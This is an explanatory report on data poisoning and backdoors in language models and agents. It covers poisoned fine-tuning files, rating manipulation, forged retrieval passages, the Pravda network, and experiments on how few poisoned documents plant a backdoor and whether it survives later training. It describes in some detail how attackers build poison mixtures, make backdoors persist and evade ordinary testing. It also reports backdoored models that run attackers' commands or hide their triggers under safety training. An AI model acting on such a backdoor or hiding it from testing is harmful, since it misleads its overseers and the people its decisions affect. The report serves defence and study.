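An agency that downloads an open-weight model inherits whatever got into the model's pretraining data and has to trust everyone who handled the model afterwards. Anyone can take a popular model, fine-tune it on poisoned examples and publish the result as an improved version. Publishing it is usually free, and fine-tuning an existing model costs far less than training a new one. The NSA, CISA and FBI warn that the damage can spread further if other developers build new models on a compromised one.

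Some tampered model files contain malicious code. Developers have often shared models in Python's pickle format, and a pickle file can include instructions that run as soon as someone opens it. These instructions could copy an agency's files or open a connection into its network before anyone uses the model. Scanners can look for such instructions, and newer formats such as safetensors store the model's parameters without executable code.

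A backdoor in a model's parameters needs no code. The file contains only numbers, like a clean model file, so a malware scanner won't detect the backdoor. If the agency converted a pickle file to safetensors, the conversion would remove any malicious code but preserve the backdoor. The backdoor can only change the model's output, so it cannot open a network connection by itself. In an agent, it can still cause harm because the surrounding software turns the model's output into actions.

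The website that hosts the file may scan it for code. The original developer has no particular reason to inspect a stranger's version. Comparing the file with the developer's release doesn't help detect poisoning in a fine-tuned version, because that version is supposed to differ.

### Files used for fine-tuning

When the benefits agency fine-tunes its model on past claims, the person who prepares the files has far more influence than a stranger posting comments. The files don't have to be picked up by a web crawl or pass a quality filter that rejects odd pages, and the whole dataset may be a few tens of thousands of files.

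*ToxScreen* (2026), a paper on detecting poisoned language models, describes how experimenters build such an attack by mixing three kinds of training example. Some contain the trigger and the output the attacker wants. Others repeat the same requests without the trigger and give a normal answer, so that the model learns to misbehave only when the trigger is present. The rest are ordinary instructions and answers, which keep the model useful. Poisoned examples made up 1%, 5% or 10% of the mixture, most often 10%. The experimenters chose these shares to build test models, so the figures don't show how small a share would work.

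A corrupt contractor could use the same method with less effort. In an archive of 20,000 claims, the contractor would misspell the clinic's name in 1%, or 200 files, and change the decisions in those files to "approve". The contractor wouldn't need to write any normal examples, because the model would learn how to treat claims with the correct spelling from the thousands of unaltered files. The main difficulty is access, since an attacker has to get a job with the contractor, bribe an employee or break into the company's computers.

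Only the agency and the contractor are likely to notice the altered decisions. If the agency kept the original case records, it could find the changes by comparing a sample of the prepared files with those records. The vendor that runs the fine-tuning would see only 200 approvals and could not know that caseworkers had denied those claims.

A fraudulent claimant cannot decide whether a claim is approved, but any fraudulent claim that succeeds enters the archive with a genuine "approve" label. Comparing the files with the original records would not reveal the fraud, because the two would match.

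### Feedback from users

When an operator trains the next version of a model on saved conversations and ratings, each user has a small influence on how that version behaves, and a group acting together can have a large one.

Few people rate a chatbot's answers. Suppose a public chatbot for benefits questions has 100,000 conversations in a month and one user in 50 leaves a rating, which gives 2,000 ratings. An attacker who adds 200 false ratings accounts for 0.2% of the conversations but 9% of the ratings. If the attacker rates only answers about one clinic, nearly all the feedback on that subject could be false. The attacker needs some accounts and patience. A tool that only caseworkers can rate is much less exposed to this attack.

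The usual example of data poisoning is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) classes it this way and recounts that Microsoft shut Tay down after 16 hours because exchanges with troll users had led it to post offensive tweets. The example is imperfect, since a chatbot can also repeat what people have just typed without any change to its parameters, but it does show how quickly hostile users find a system that imitates them. Someone who wanted a model to be slightly too generous to one clinic would take care to avoid a failure as public and obvious as Tay's.

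The operator has the ratings and can check them for a burst from new accounts. An agency using a commercial service would have to rely on the vendor to run that check and to know which answers about benefits were right.

### Text the model reads after deployment

An attacker who cannot change the training data may still control some of the model's input. A forged page in the policy manuals, for example, changes that input but not the model's parameters. The model can work exactly as its developer intended and still give the wrong answer, because it is designed to use the documents in its input.

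At the benefits agency, the software splits the policy manuals into passages and converts each one into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. When a claim arrives, the software converts that too, finds the passages with the closest numbers and adds them to the model's input. An attacker needs a passage that matches closely enough to be selected and also steers the model. A forged passage could begin by describing a typical claim from the attacker's clinic, which would help it rank highly, and continue with an invented rule that such claims need no further review.

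A large collection offers little protection. If the software fetches five passages and one is forged, the model receives it with only four others, whether the manuals contain 1,000 passages or a million. Genuine passages that contradict the forged one may help, but there may be none if the invented rule concerns an obscure point.

The attacker needs editing permission or a stolen account to change the agency's own manuals. If the system searches the web, publishing a page may be enough. The agency can notice either attack if it records which passages the software fetched for each claim, and can stop it by deleting the page or blocking the site.

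Some agents also have what engineers call memory: they keep notes from one task and read them during later ones. A claimant's letter might say that head office has exempted a certain clinic from review. If the agent saves that as a fact, the note could affect other people's claims for months after staff have closed the claimant's file. Staff can solve the problem by deleting the note, but only if they know it exists.

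Demos, a British think tank, measured something close to web-search poisoning in 2026. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the study, Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five AI models about claims made by the Foundation to Battle Injustice. The foundation is a Russian propaganda organisation founded by the late mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin and sanctioned by the European Union. About one answer in six supported or amplified its claims, another 31% used them without mentioning their source, and 52% rejected them. In one case, a model from the French company Mistral confirmed a false story about Ukrainian officials mining cryptocurrency at state power stations and cited the foundation as its source.

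Demos uses the term "RAG poisoning", after retrieval-augmented generation, for placing false material on credible-looking sites where chatbots will find it. Because its study audited what was already online, it could not vary the number of planted pages as a controlled experiment could. An agency therefore cannot use the results to determine how many forged pages its own system could tolerate.

### The Pravda network

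The best-known attempt to influence chatbots from outside is the Pravda network, a set of pro-Russian websites. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that VIGINUM, a French government agency, exposed more than 190 of the sites in February 2024, and that the network published over 3.6 million articles that year. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the sites carry no original content, only material collected from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Few people read them, and The Decoder found that one had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day.

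In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, concluded that the network's real audience was probably AI systems, because it published so many articles for so few readers. This tactic is usually called "LLM grooming". A month later NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories the network had spread, and reported that the chatbots repeated the stories in 33% of their answers.

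News coverage often presented this as poisoned training data. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) has that claim in its title, but the NewsGuard statement it quotes refers to the chatbots' "retrieved data". The difference matters to an agency because it can switch off web search or block a list of sites in an afternoon, but it can't remove an article from a model already trained on it.

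Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reported a much less alarming result in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. In April 2025 they put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok, four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland, for a total of 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. The chatbots cited Pravda sites in 34 answers (8%), and only four of those used the link to support the false claim. Most of the others rejected the claim or warned that it was unverified, though about a third presented the Pravda site as one side of a set of conflicting reports.

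The researchers attribute the citations to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. The three prompts about well-known false claims that major news outlets had debunked produced no Pravda citations. All 34 citations came from narrow questions. Five prompts taken from NewsGuard produced 14, and five that closely followed obscure Pravda stories, such as ones about alleged biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia, produced 20. A search on such subjects may turn up little besides Pravda articles.

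Alyukov and colleagues also criticise NewsGuard's method. They say NewsGuard did not publish its full set of prompts, used obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and counted some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. That would explain part of the gap between NewsGuard's 33% and their own 5%. The rest may come from the choice of chatbots and questions, and 13 prompts are too few to settle a general rate. They call their own study preliminary and accept that a campaign could deliberately target data voids. They doubt that Pravda does, because it copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject.

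Later results depend heavily on what the testers ask. Journalists at the German broadcaster NDR found that chatbots named the network as a source for only two of 30 questions, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*. In October 2026 GDI, a group that tracks disinformation, chose subjects with little mainstream coverage. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral Large in 71%. These percentages are not directly comparable with those of Alyukov and colleagues, who counted only answers that confirmed a known falsehood, whereas GDI counted repeated claims. But the pattern fits the data-void explanation well.

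A data void explains why the chatbot used the Pravda page, but somebody still had to put the page there. Lawfare describes how a false story can saturate fringe websites until AI systems that summarise the web repeat it, whether or not anyone planned to target those systems. Alyukov and colleagues argue, probably correctly, that ordinary users rarely ask such narrow questions, but an intelligence analyst might ask about a laboratory in Armenia as part of routine work. GenAI.mil's version of Gemini checks its answers against stored search results.

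None of these results shows that the Pravda network has changed a model's parameters. A citation suggests that the chatbot found the page through a search. To isolate the effect of training, researchers would have to switch search off and compare models trained on the articles with similar models that were not. Commercial developers do not publish enough about their data for outsiders to do that. At least one developer has removed the Pravda sites, and other domains under EU sanctions, from its model's training data without waiting for proof. *TildeOpen LLM* describes how the team did this and says that, to the team's knowledge, nobody had filtered propaganda this way before.

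There is better evidence that Russian operators want this to work. Главком's *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg reporting, describes 73 leaked documents about the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under US, British and EU sanctions. One plan for Germany called for about 200,000 web pages and at least 100 edits a month, partly to "train" six AI platforms. Bloomberg found three Wikipedia-like sites that matched a similar proposal for Armenia, and their hosting company later took them down. The documents are evidence of intent but not of success, because an influence contractor has an incentive to promise its clients impressive results.

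### Cases in government

The audits of Russian propaganda tested commercial chatbots, and researchers ran the controlled attacks on their own machines. The NSA, CISA and FBI call split-view and frontrunning poisoning viable threats to anyone who uses web-scale data, but their guidance includes no example of an attacker corrupting a government system's training data.

An agency could have such a case without knowing it. The benefits agency's caseworkers see only recommendations, and a wrongful approval caused by a planted file looks the same as one caused by an ordinary mistake. To confirm an attack, investigators would have to find the planted file and show that the model behaves differently without it. They would need to retrain the model or have a version saved from before the file was added.

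## How many poisoned documents a backdoor needs

According to figures from Graf and colleagues, an attacker could get about 250 poisoned pages into a training set by posting about 6,300 comments. The attack works only if 250 pages can change a model that also trains on billions of words of ordinary text. An experiment published in October 2025 gave strong evidence that researchers had been wrong to measure poison as a percentage of the training data, at least for a simple backdoor. By that measure, 250 pages had looked far too few.

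### How a few examples create a backdoor

The corrupt contractor's 200 files pair a misspelled clinic name with the decision "approve". If the model initially gives "approve" a probability of 10% on claims like these, and "deny" 90%, the penalty on each altered file is −ln 0.1, or about 2.3.

Training tends to produce a model that treats the misspelling as a special case and handles other claims as before, because this lowers the total penalty. Raising "approve" to 50% only on claims with the misspelling reduces the penalty by 1.6 on each altered file, or about 320 in total, and adds nothing elsewhere because no honest file contains the misspelling. Raising it to 50% on similar claims without the misspelling as well would give the same reduction, but if the archive also contains 10,000 honest denials of such claims, it would add about 0.6 to the penalty on each, or about 5,900 in total.

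Adding more honest files would further discourage the model from being generous in general, but it would do little to weaken the special case, since none of those files shows the misspelling followed by a denial. This is some reason to expect the amount of clean data to matter less than it might seem, though we can't tell from this how many altered files are enough.

Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, judge an attack partly by its clean performance, which is how closely the poisoned model matches an unpoisoned one on inputs without the trigger. Backdoors often do well on this measure. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports backdoors in simple image classifiers that worked on 97% to 100% of triggered images. On a dataset of clothing pictures, the largest drop in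 accuracy on images without the trigger was 3.3 percentage points, at a poisoning rate of 20%.

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) gives an exact theoretical solution for backdooring a model with a single artificial neuron. Let π be the share of one class of examples that the attacker alters, and α the strength of the trigger, such as how visible a mark on an image is. If the model can only weigh features fixed in advance, α has to grow in proportion to π^(−1/2), so an attacker who cuts π by a factor of 100 needs a trigger ten times as strong. If the model learns its own features, as neural networks normally do, α grows only as π^(−1/4), and the same cut requires a trigger about three times as strong. In both cases the effect on ordinary accuracy shrinks at least as fast as π², so it is almost zero at small doses.

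Seddik and Seddik's experiments on image classifiers showed the same gap. But their result still depends on the share of the training data that is poisoned, so an attack with a trigger of fixed strength would weaken as the clean data grew. The theory helps explain why small amounts of poison can work, but it doesn't explain why the number of poisoned examples needed would stay constant.

### The earlier assumption

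In 2024 Zhang and colleagues showed that an attacker who controlled 0.1% of a model's pretraining data could plant several kinds of backdoor. They trained models of every size on the same amount of text. Developers normally train larger models on more text, and a common rule of thumb, called Chinchilla-optimal training, is about 20 tokens for each parameter. Under that rule, if a backdoor needs a fixed share of the data, a model with ten times as many parameters needs ten times as much poisoned text, which makes larger models somewhat harder to poison.

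Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came mainly from the UK government's AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic. They called their experiments the largest on pretraining poisoning to date.

### Seventy-two training runs

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, which made eight combinations of model and dataset. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions and repeated every run with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

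The backdoor was supposed to make a model produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then randomly chosen tokens. The researchers picked this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining. Many behaviours that are more harmful, such as complying with requests that a model should refuse, can be measured only after developers have taught the model to refuse.

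To score the attack, Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 unseen passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity is the exponential of the average penalty per token. A model choosing evenly among 50 tokens would have a perplexity of 50, and gibberish scores far higher than ordinary prose. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

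The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250 or 500, and by the end of training the rise exceeded 200. Nobody tested a number between 100 and 250, so the threshold for this behaviour could lie anywhere in that range.

The poisoned documents averaged about 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on about 260 billion tokens:

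420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

The table compares the dose that worked with the number of documents of the same length that would make up 0.1% of each dataset.

| Model size | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share of the data | Documents needed to reach 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
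| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

The smallest model trained on an average of 48 million tokens of clean text between poisoned documents. The largest trained on about a billion and still learned the backdoor. The backdoors also appeared at similar points in training across model sizes. Halfway through, every model given 500 poisoned documents had trained on about 250 of them, and the backdoor's effect grew with that count.

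Model size and data grew together in most of these runs, so two effects could be cancelling out. Larger models learn more from each example, which might offset the extra clean text. The runs with half and double the data partly separate the two effects by varying the clean data fourfold while keeping model size fixed, and 250 documents were still enough. But fourfold is a fairly narrow range, and these runs covered only the two smaller models.

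### Counting documents and counting training steps

In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers published copies saved throughout its training. They resumed training from a copy saved halfway through, adding examples in which the text switched from English to German after a trigger. This is a narrower change than producing gibberish, because the model has to keep writing sensible text. Across poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, attack success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

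The one exception was that the model needed more poisoned examples in total to learn the backdoor when the researchers put more of them in each batch. A batch is the group of training examples a model processes before each adjustment to its parameters, which engineers call a gradient step.

The paper's hypothesis is that a model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data. Fifty poisoned examples in one batch jointly produce one adjustment to the model, while the same 50 spread over 50 batches produce 50 adjustments, each starting from where the previous ones left the model. An attacker who plants 250 documents in a huge web collection doesn't need to arrange this spread, because random shuffling will put almost all of them in different batches.

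The number of steps can't be the only factor either. In another test, Pythia learned the German switch after four steps, each on a batch of 1,024 poisoned examples. When the researchers held the size of the adjustments constant, it made no difference whether the model had previously trained on 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 batches of clean text. The attack changed none of Pythia's scores on eight standard tests by more than one percentage point.

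### The same pattern in fine-tuning

An agency is more likely to fine-tune a model than to pretrain one, so the fine-tuning experiments are closer to what it would do. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. They mixed the poisoned examples with an equal number of harmful requests that the model refused, plus varying amounts of harmless conversation. Raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on attack success, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. They checked one model in detail, trained on 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000. It complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and refused all those without it.

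They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service. The attack that made the model switch to German passed an 80% success rate with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000. Ninety examples make up 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest.

The researchers fitted a formula to these results:

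S = (2/n)^(r^k)

Here S is the attack success rate, n the size of the dataset, k the number of poisoned examples, and r a constant of about 0.9. The formula implies that an 80% success rate requires only about 17% more poisoned examples when the dataset grows from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same data, so the 17% is a rough guide.

The constant depends on the training set-up. When the researchers changed how far each training step moved GPT-3.5 Turbo's parameters, the number of poisoned examples needed to pass 80% ranged from 20 to 90. Llama also needed fewer examples than GPT-3.5 Turbo to learn to comply with harmful requests. Nobody outside OpenAI can say why, because the company does not publish how its fine-tuning service works.

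For the benefits agency, the implication is that a bigger archive may not help. If it fine-tuned on 200,000 claims instead of 20,000, the contractor's 200 altered files would fall from 1% of the data to 0.1%, but the attack might work almost as well. (Two hundred may or may not be enough in either case, because nobody has tested this particular behaviour.)

### What further clean training does

Training on clean text after the last poisoned example can weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues trained Pythia until the German-switching backdoor worked almost every time, then continued on clean data alone for at least 1,700 steps. Attack success fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. They had only three mixtures to compare, so they declined to say why some backdoors lasted longer than others.

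They also gave Pythia five poisoned batches almost at the end of its original training and then let it finish on clean data. Attack success fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so going from 10 to 100 steps removed about as much of the effect as going from 100 to 1,000. The first clean steps could even help an attacker. Just after poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German on phrases that only resembled the trigger, which might have given the backdoor away. A little clean training quickly removed most of those mistakes, while much of the backdoor remained.

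The decay went further in the Llama experiments. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought attack success close to zero. This does not contradict the finding that the amount of clean data hardly matters, because the main experiments scattered the poison throughout training, so the model kept training on more poisoned examples. An attacker who posts on the open web cannot choose the order of the training data, but ordinary shuffling scatters the poison.

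### Where the share of poison still matters

A percentage remains a sensible measure of general damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted varying shares of the pretraining text of small models and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The relative rise in perplexity followed an approximate power law:

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

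Here ε is the share of poisoned tokens, while C and a depend on the model and how long it has trained. Someone who wants to make a model useless therefore needs more poison as the dataset grows. A backdoor doesn't have this requirement because it doesn't change how the model handles ordinary text, so a developer who watches only the average penalty on clean text will probably not notice it.

Poisoning that shifts a model's opinions without any trigger may fall in between. In Graf and colleagues' smallest model, with 65 million parameters, planted comments raised the preference for the favoured company by 3 percentage points when they made up 0.001% of the training tokens, 9.5 points at 0.01% and 18.6 points at 0.1%. After fine-tuning, the shifts were 1.8, 5.5 and 7.4 points. The effect grows with the dose, but because these figures come from one model size, the number of comments and their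 share of the data probably rose together, so we can't tell which of the two mattered.

*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) challenges the constant-number finding more directly. Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, on 5,000 poisoned examples whose prompts began with a particular first name, then measured how often the model answered in German when it saw that name. Without clean examples, the backdoor barely worked, and even twenty times as many poisoned examples produced German in at most 4% of replies. Adding clean examples made the backdoor much stronger, and in another model, Gemma-3-4b, the rate rose from 0% to 98.7%. With the total dataset size fixed, the rate peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the examples were poisoned and fell to zero when all of them were.

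Here the same number of poisoned examples gave very different results depending on the clean data around them, which the simple rule does not predict. A plausible explanation is that the model needs clean examples for contrast, to learn that the name makes the difference. Souly and colleagues would not have seen this effect in their Llama experiments, because they always paired the poisoned examples with an equal number of refusals. If the result holds more widely, following advice to dilute suspect data with clean data could sometimes make a backdoor stronger.

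### Harder behaviours

Producing gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach a model, and an attacker would rarely want it. Souly and colleagues left open whether more complicated behaviours need more poisoned documents, and later experiments suggest that they do.

Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to take a hidden action while using software tools. In 161 runs with varying amounts of poisoned and clean data, the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and it became common from about 1,000. This supports the part of the original finding that the number of poisoned examples matters rather than their share of the data, but the number needed was many times higher than for the switch to German. Chance also played a large part near the threshold. Four runs with identical data and different random seeds had attack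 success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%, so a single run near the threshold is weak evidence of whether that number of poisoned examples is safe.

250 documents were not enough to plant a harder behaviour during pretraining. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models to operate a computer and tried to make them run an attacker's command. They tried each test prompt 32 times and counted it as a success if any attempt worked. With 250 poisoned documents, the success rate was zero in models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. With 2,500, the highest rate in a finished agent was 1.4%. Using many more poisoned documents did produce a working backdoor.

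These results don't refute Souly and colleagues, because the two teams measured at different stages. Hu and colleagues scored their low-dose agents mostly after post-training, so a rate of zero could mean that the model never learned the backdoor or that later training removed it. Their runs also don't establish that the harder behaviour takes a constant number of poisoned documents. With 50,000 documents and the same kind of trigger, the finished agents succeeded on 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% of prompts, in order of model size. Under a strict constant-number rule, these rates should be similar, but each comes from a single training run. At a higher dose, where the team trained three copies of the largest model, the rates ranged from 3.8% to 20%, so much of the variation between sizes could be chance.

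The largest model that Souly and colleagues poisoned from scratch had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models have, and they did not apply realistic post-training to their pretrained models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that their result makes poisoning large data collections more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data. In a training dataset of 10 trillion tokens, those documents would account for about one token in 24 million. That dataset would be nearly 40 times the size of the largest one in the experiment, so applying the 250-document figure to it is an extrapolation.

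## Whether a backdoor survives later training and reaches a working agent

An agency almost never uses a model straight after pretraining. The model first goes through post-training, usually on data that the vendor has chosen more carefully than web text, and a backdoor from poisoned web pages has to survive this before it can affect anyone's claim. Experiments since 2024 have produced conflicting results on whether it would.

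### How clean training can weaken a backdoor

The main reason to expect a backdoor to survive later training is that clean training data rarely contains the trigger. But the parameters that produce the backdoor also affect the model's other behavior, so later training that adjusts them for another purpose can weaken the backdoor.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, describe the effect of one small step of clean training with an approximation:

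L_after ≈ L_before − η × (g_b · g_c)

Here L is the model's penalty on the attacker's chosen output when the trigger is present, so a lower L means a stronger backdoor. The size of the training step is η. For each parameter, g_b gives the rate at which L rises as that parameter increases, and g_c gives the same rate for the penalty on clean data. The dot means multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. The step weakens the backdoor if this sum is negative, strengthens it if the sum is positive, and leaves it almost unchanged if the sum is close to zero.

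Suppose the benefits agency bought a model that already approved any claim with the misspelled clinic name. Fine-tuning it on hundreds of denied claims with the clinic's name spelled correctly might well weaken the backdoor, because the model would be learning to deny very similar inputs. Training it to write politer letters would probably weaken the backdoor much less.

The formula covers only one step, and g_b and g_c change during training. Zhan and colleagues studied a longer run by fine-tuning backdoors into three open-weight coding models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. At first the backdoors worked in every triggered test. After 3,000 steps of clean fine-tuning, they worked in 8%, 20% and 7% of tests. Reinforcement learning on coding tasks then left the rates almost unchanged, at 7%, 20% and 8%. A plausible reason is that this stage rewarded the models for solving problems that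 never contained the trigger.

Whether the backdoor survived depended heavily on how strong it was at the start. Among versions of one model that differed mainly in initial backdoor strength, the weakest backdoors still worked in 23% of tests after clean fine-tuning, and the strongest in up to 95%. An attacker who controls a model before its release can also prepare the backdoor to survive later training, which raised the backdoor's final success rate in the 7-billion-parameter model from 20% to 76%. However, the largest model solved 101 of 300 standard coding problems before the attack and only 20 afterwards, so anyone who compared it with the original would have noticed a problem.

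That warning sign may be avoidable. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) found that reinforcement learning restored the ordinary performance of backdoored coding agents but left the backdoor in place.

### The sleeper agents study

The best-known work on this question is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in 2024. They trained models to behave normally until a trigger appeared, then tried to remove the hidden behaviour with standard safety training. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, the behaviour could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human preferences, and adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they looked safer in tests but kept the backdoor.

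Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) point out in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* that Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors after pretraining, by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data. Someone who can only post on the web has no access to the fine-tuning stage. Hubinger's study showed that safety training can fail to remove an existing backdoor, but it could not show that poisoned web pages would create a lasting one.

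Even for backdoors planted by fine-tuning, survival may depend on which cleaning methods researchers try. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a blog post about a similar experiment on two Llama models, predicts that one further kind of training would have removed the original backdoors. The post does not call the 2024 paper wrong, but says it left out techniques that would have worked. This remains a prediction because the post's experiment used different models and a different set-up.

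Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data for models with between 600 million and 7 billion parameters, then put the models through clean fine-tuning and clean preference training. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect afterwards. One made the model produce gibberish after a trigger, in up to 100% of tests. Another made it repeat the text of its prompt, which could expose private instructions. The third needed no trigger and made the model favour a chosen product or a factual error. The fourth, which was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, did not measurably survive.

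All four attacks affected only what the models wrote. None of them made a model act on a computer.

### From poisoned web text to an agent

Hu and colleagues, whose runs with 250 poisoned documents failed, tested that with far more of them in the same October 2026 study. They assumed an attacker who could add documents to the pretraining data but had no other access to the model and did not know how the developer would train it. The hidden behaviour was to run the attacker's code on the user's computer.

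The models had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and used the Qwen3 design. Each was trained from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text. At the main dose, 0.1% of those tokens were poisoned, or about 500,000 short documents for the more effective form of the poison.

All later training used clean data. The researchers fine-tuned each model on about 144,000 examples, roughly half general tasks and half computer commands, with some safety examples added. They then used preference training on 9,369 pairs of answers and reinforcement learning on 200 computer tasks. They trained three copies of every poisoned model, each with a different random seed.

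They then gave each finished agent about 1,000 triggered requests and 32 attempts at each. One set of requests contained a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other contained the kind of text that occurs naturally at one particular company. The table gives the average results for the more effective form of poison.

| Trigger | Model size | Requests with at least one success in 32 attempts | Range across the three copies | Success per attempt |
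|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.5–30.6% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary text | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 24.4–83.5% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary text | 4 billion | 92.7% | 87.9–96.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.0–3.6% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.3–9.4% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% | 3.8–20.0% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues argue that 32 attempts is a fair test because a deployed agent meets a trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for a busy agent, but the per-attempt rates are a better guide to a single encounter. An agent with 4 billion parameters would try to run the attacker's code in about half of its encounters with the ordinary-text trigger and about one in 55 encounters with the rare string.

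In one of the largest models, the rare string worked on 4.0% of attempts. If every request had carried that same chance, 32 attempts would have produced at least one success on about 73% of requests, but the actual figure was 20%. The backdoor must therefore have worked repeatedly on some requests and rarely or never on most.

On average, success rose with model size for both triggers. The evidence is stronger for ordinary text, where even the worst of the three largest models did better than the best medium-sized one. With the rare string, the ranges overlap.

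Later training did not remove the backdoor, and the first stage, fine-tuning, made it easier to detect. After pretraining, the ordinary-text trigger worked on an average of 30.2% of requests in the largest models, with individual copies ranging from 1.3% to 85.0%. The average rose to 92.0% after fine-tuning and stayed close to that after preference training (91.3%) and reinforcement learning (92.7%). Hu and colleagues attribute the low initial rates to format, since a pretrained model has not yet learned to respond to requests the way an agent does. A developer who tested only the pretrained model could have missed the backdoor.

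Ordinary testing did not reveal the poisoning. On five standard benchmarks, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned model. After all the training, their first word matched the reference command 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the clean agent. None of the post-trained models produced the attacker's command on the 300 ordinary test requests. The clean agents never produced it, even when the trigger was present, so the poison was the cause when poisoned agents did.

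These agents were fairly weak. The 4-billion-parameter ones reproduced the whole reference command only 11.5% of the time (11.9% without poison). Each test required a single response rather than a long task, and the researchers scored the text of the commands instead of running them. A second language model checked a sample and classified 98.5% of the ordinary-text successes and 93.7% of the rare-string ones as commands that would have run the attacker's code.

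### What happens with less poison

Half a million documents is 2,000 times the number that was enough to make models produce gibberish. Based on figures from Graf and colleagues, an attacker would have to post about 12.6 million web comments to get half a million into a training set, if each comment counted as one document.

Hu and colleagues reduced the number of poisoned documents for the rare-string trigger in a 4-billion-parameter model. The finished agent ran the attacker's code on 0.04% of attempts with 50,000 documents and on 0.07% with 2,500. The researchers attributed the higher rate to chance. The rate was zero on the same tasks without the trigger, so a trace of the backdoor seems to have survived even with 2,500 poisoned documents.

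The more worrying trigger, ordinary text, has had less testing at low doses. With 2,500 documents, it never set off the attack in the finished 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter agents. At 4 billion parameters, the team tried it only with 250 documents, a dose that failed at every size. Nobody knows where between 250 and 500,000 documents the 92.7% attack stops working.

### Why stated rules worked better than sample conversations

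Some of the poisoned documents were sample conversations in which an assistant received the trigger and responded as the attacker wanted. Others were prose that stated the rule as fact. At 4 billion parameters, stated rules produced the 92.7% result for ordinary text, while sample conversations reached only 3.2%. For the rare string, stated rules reached 10.5% and sample conversations 0.0%.

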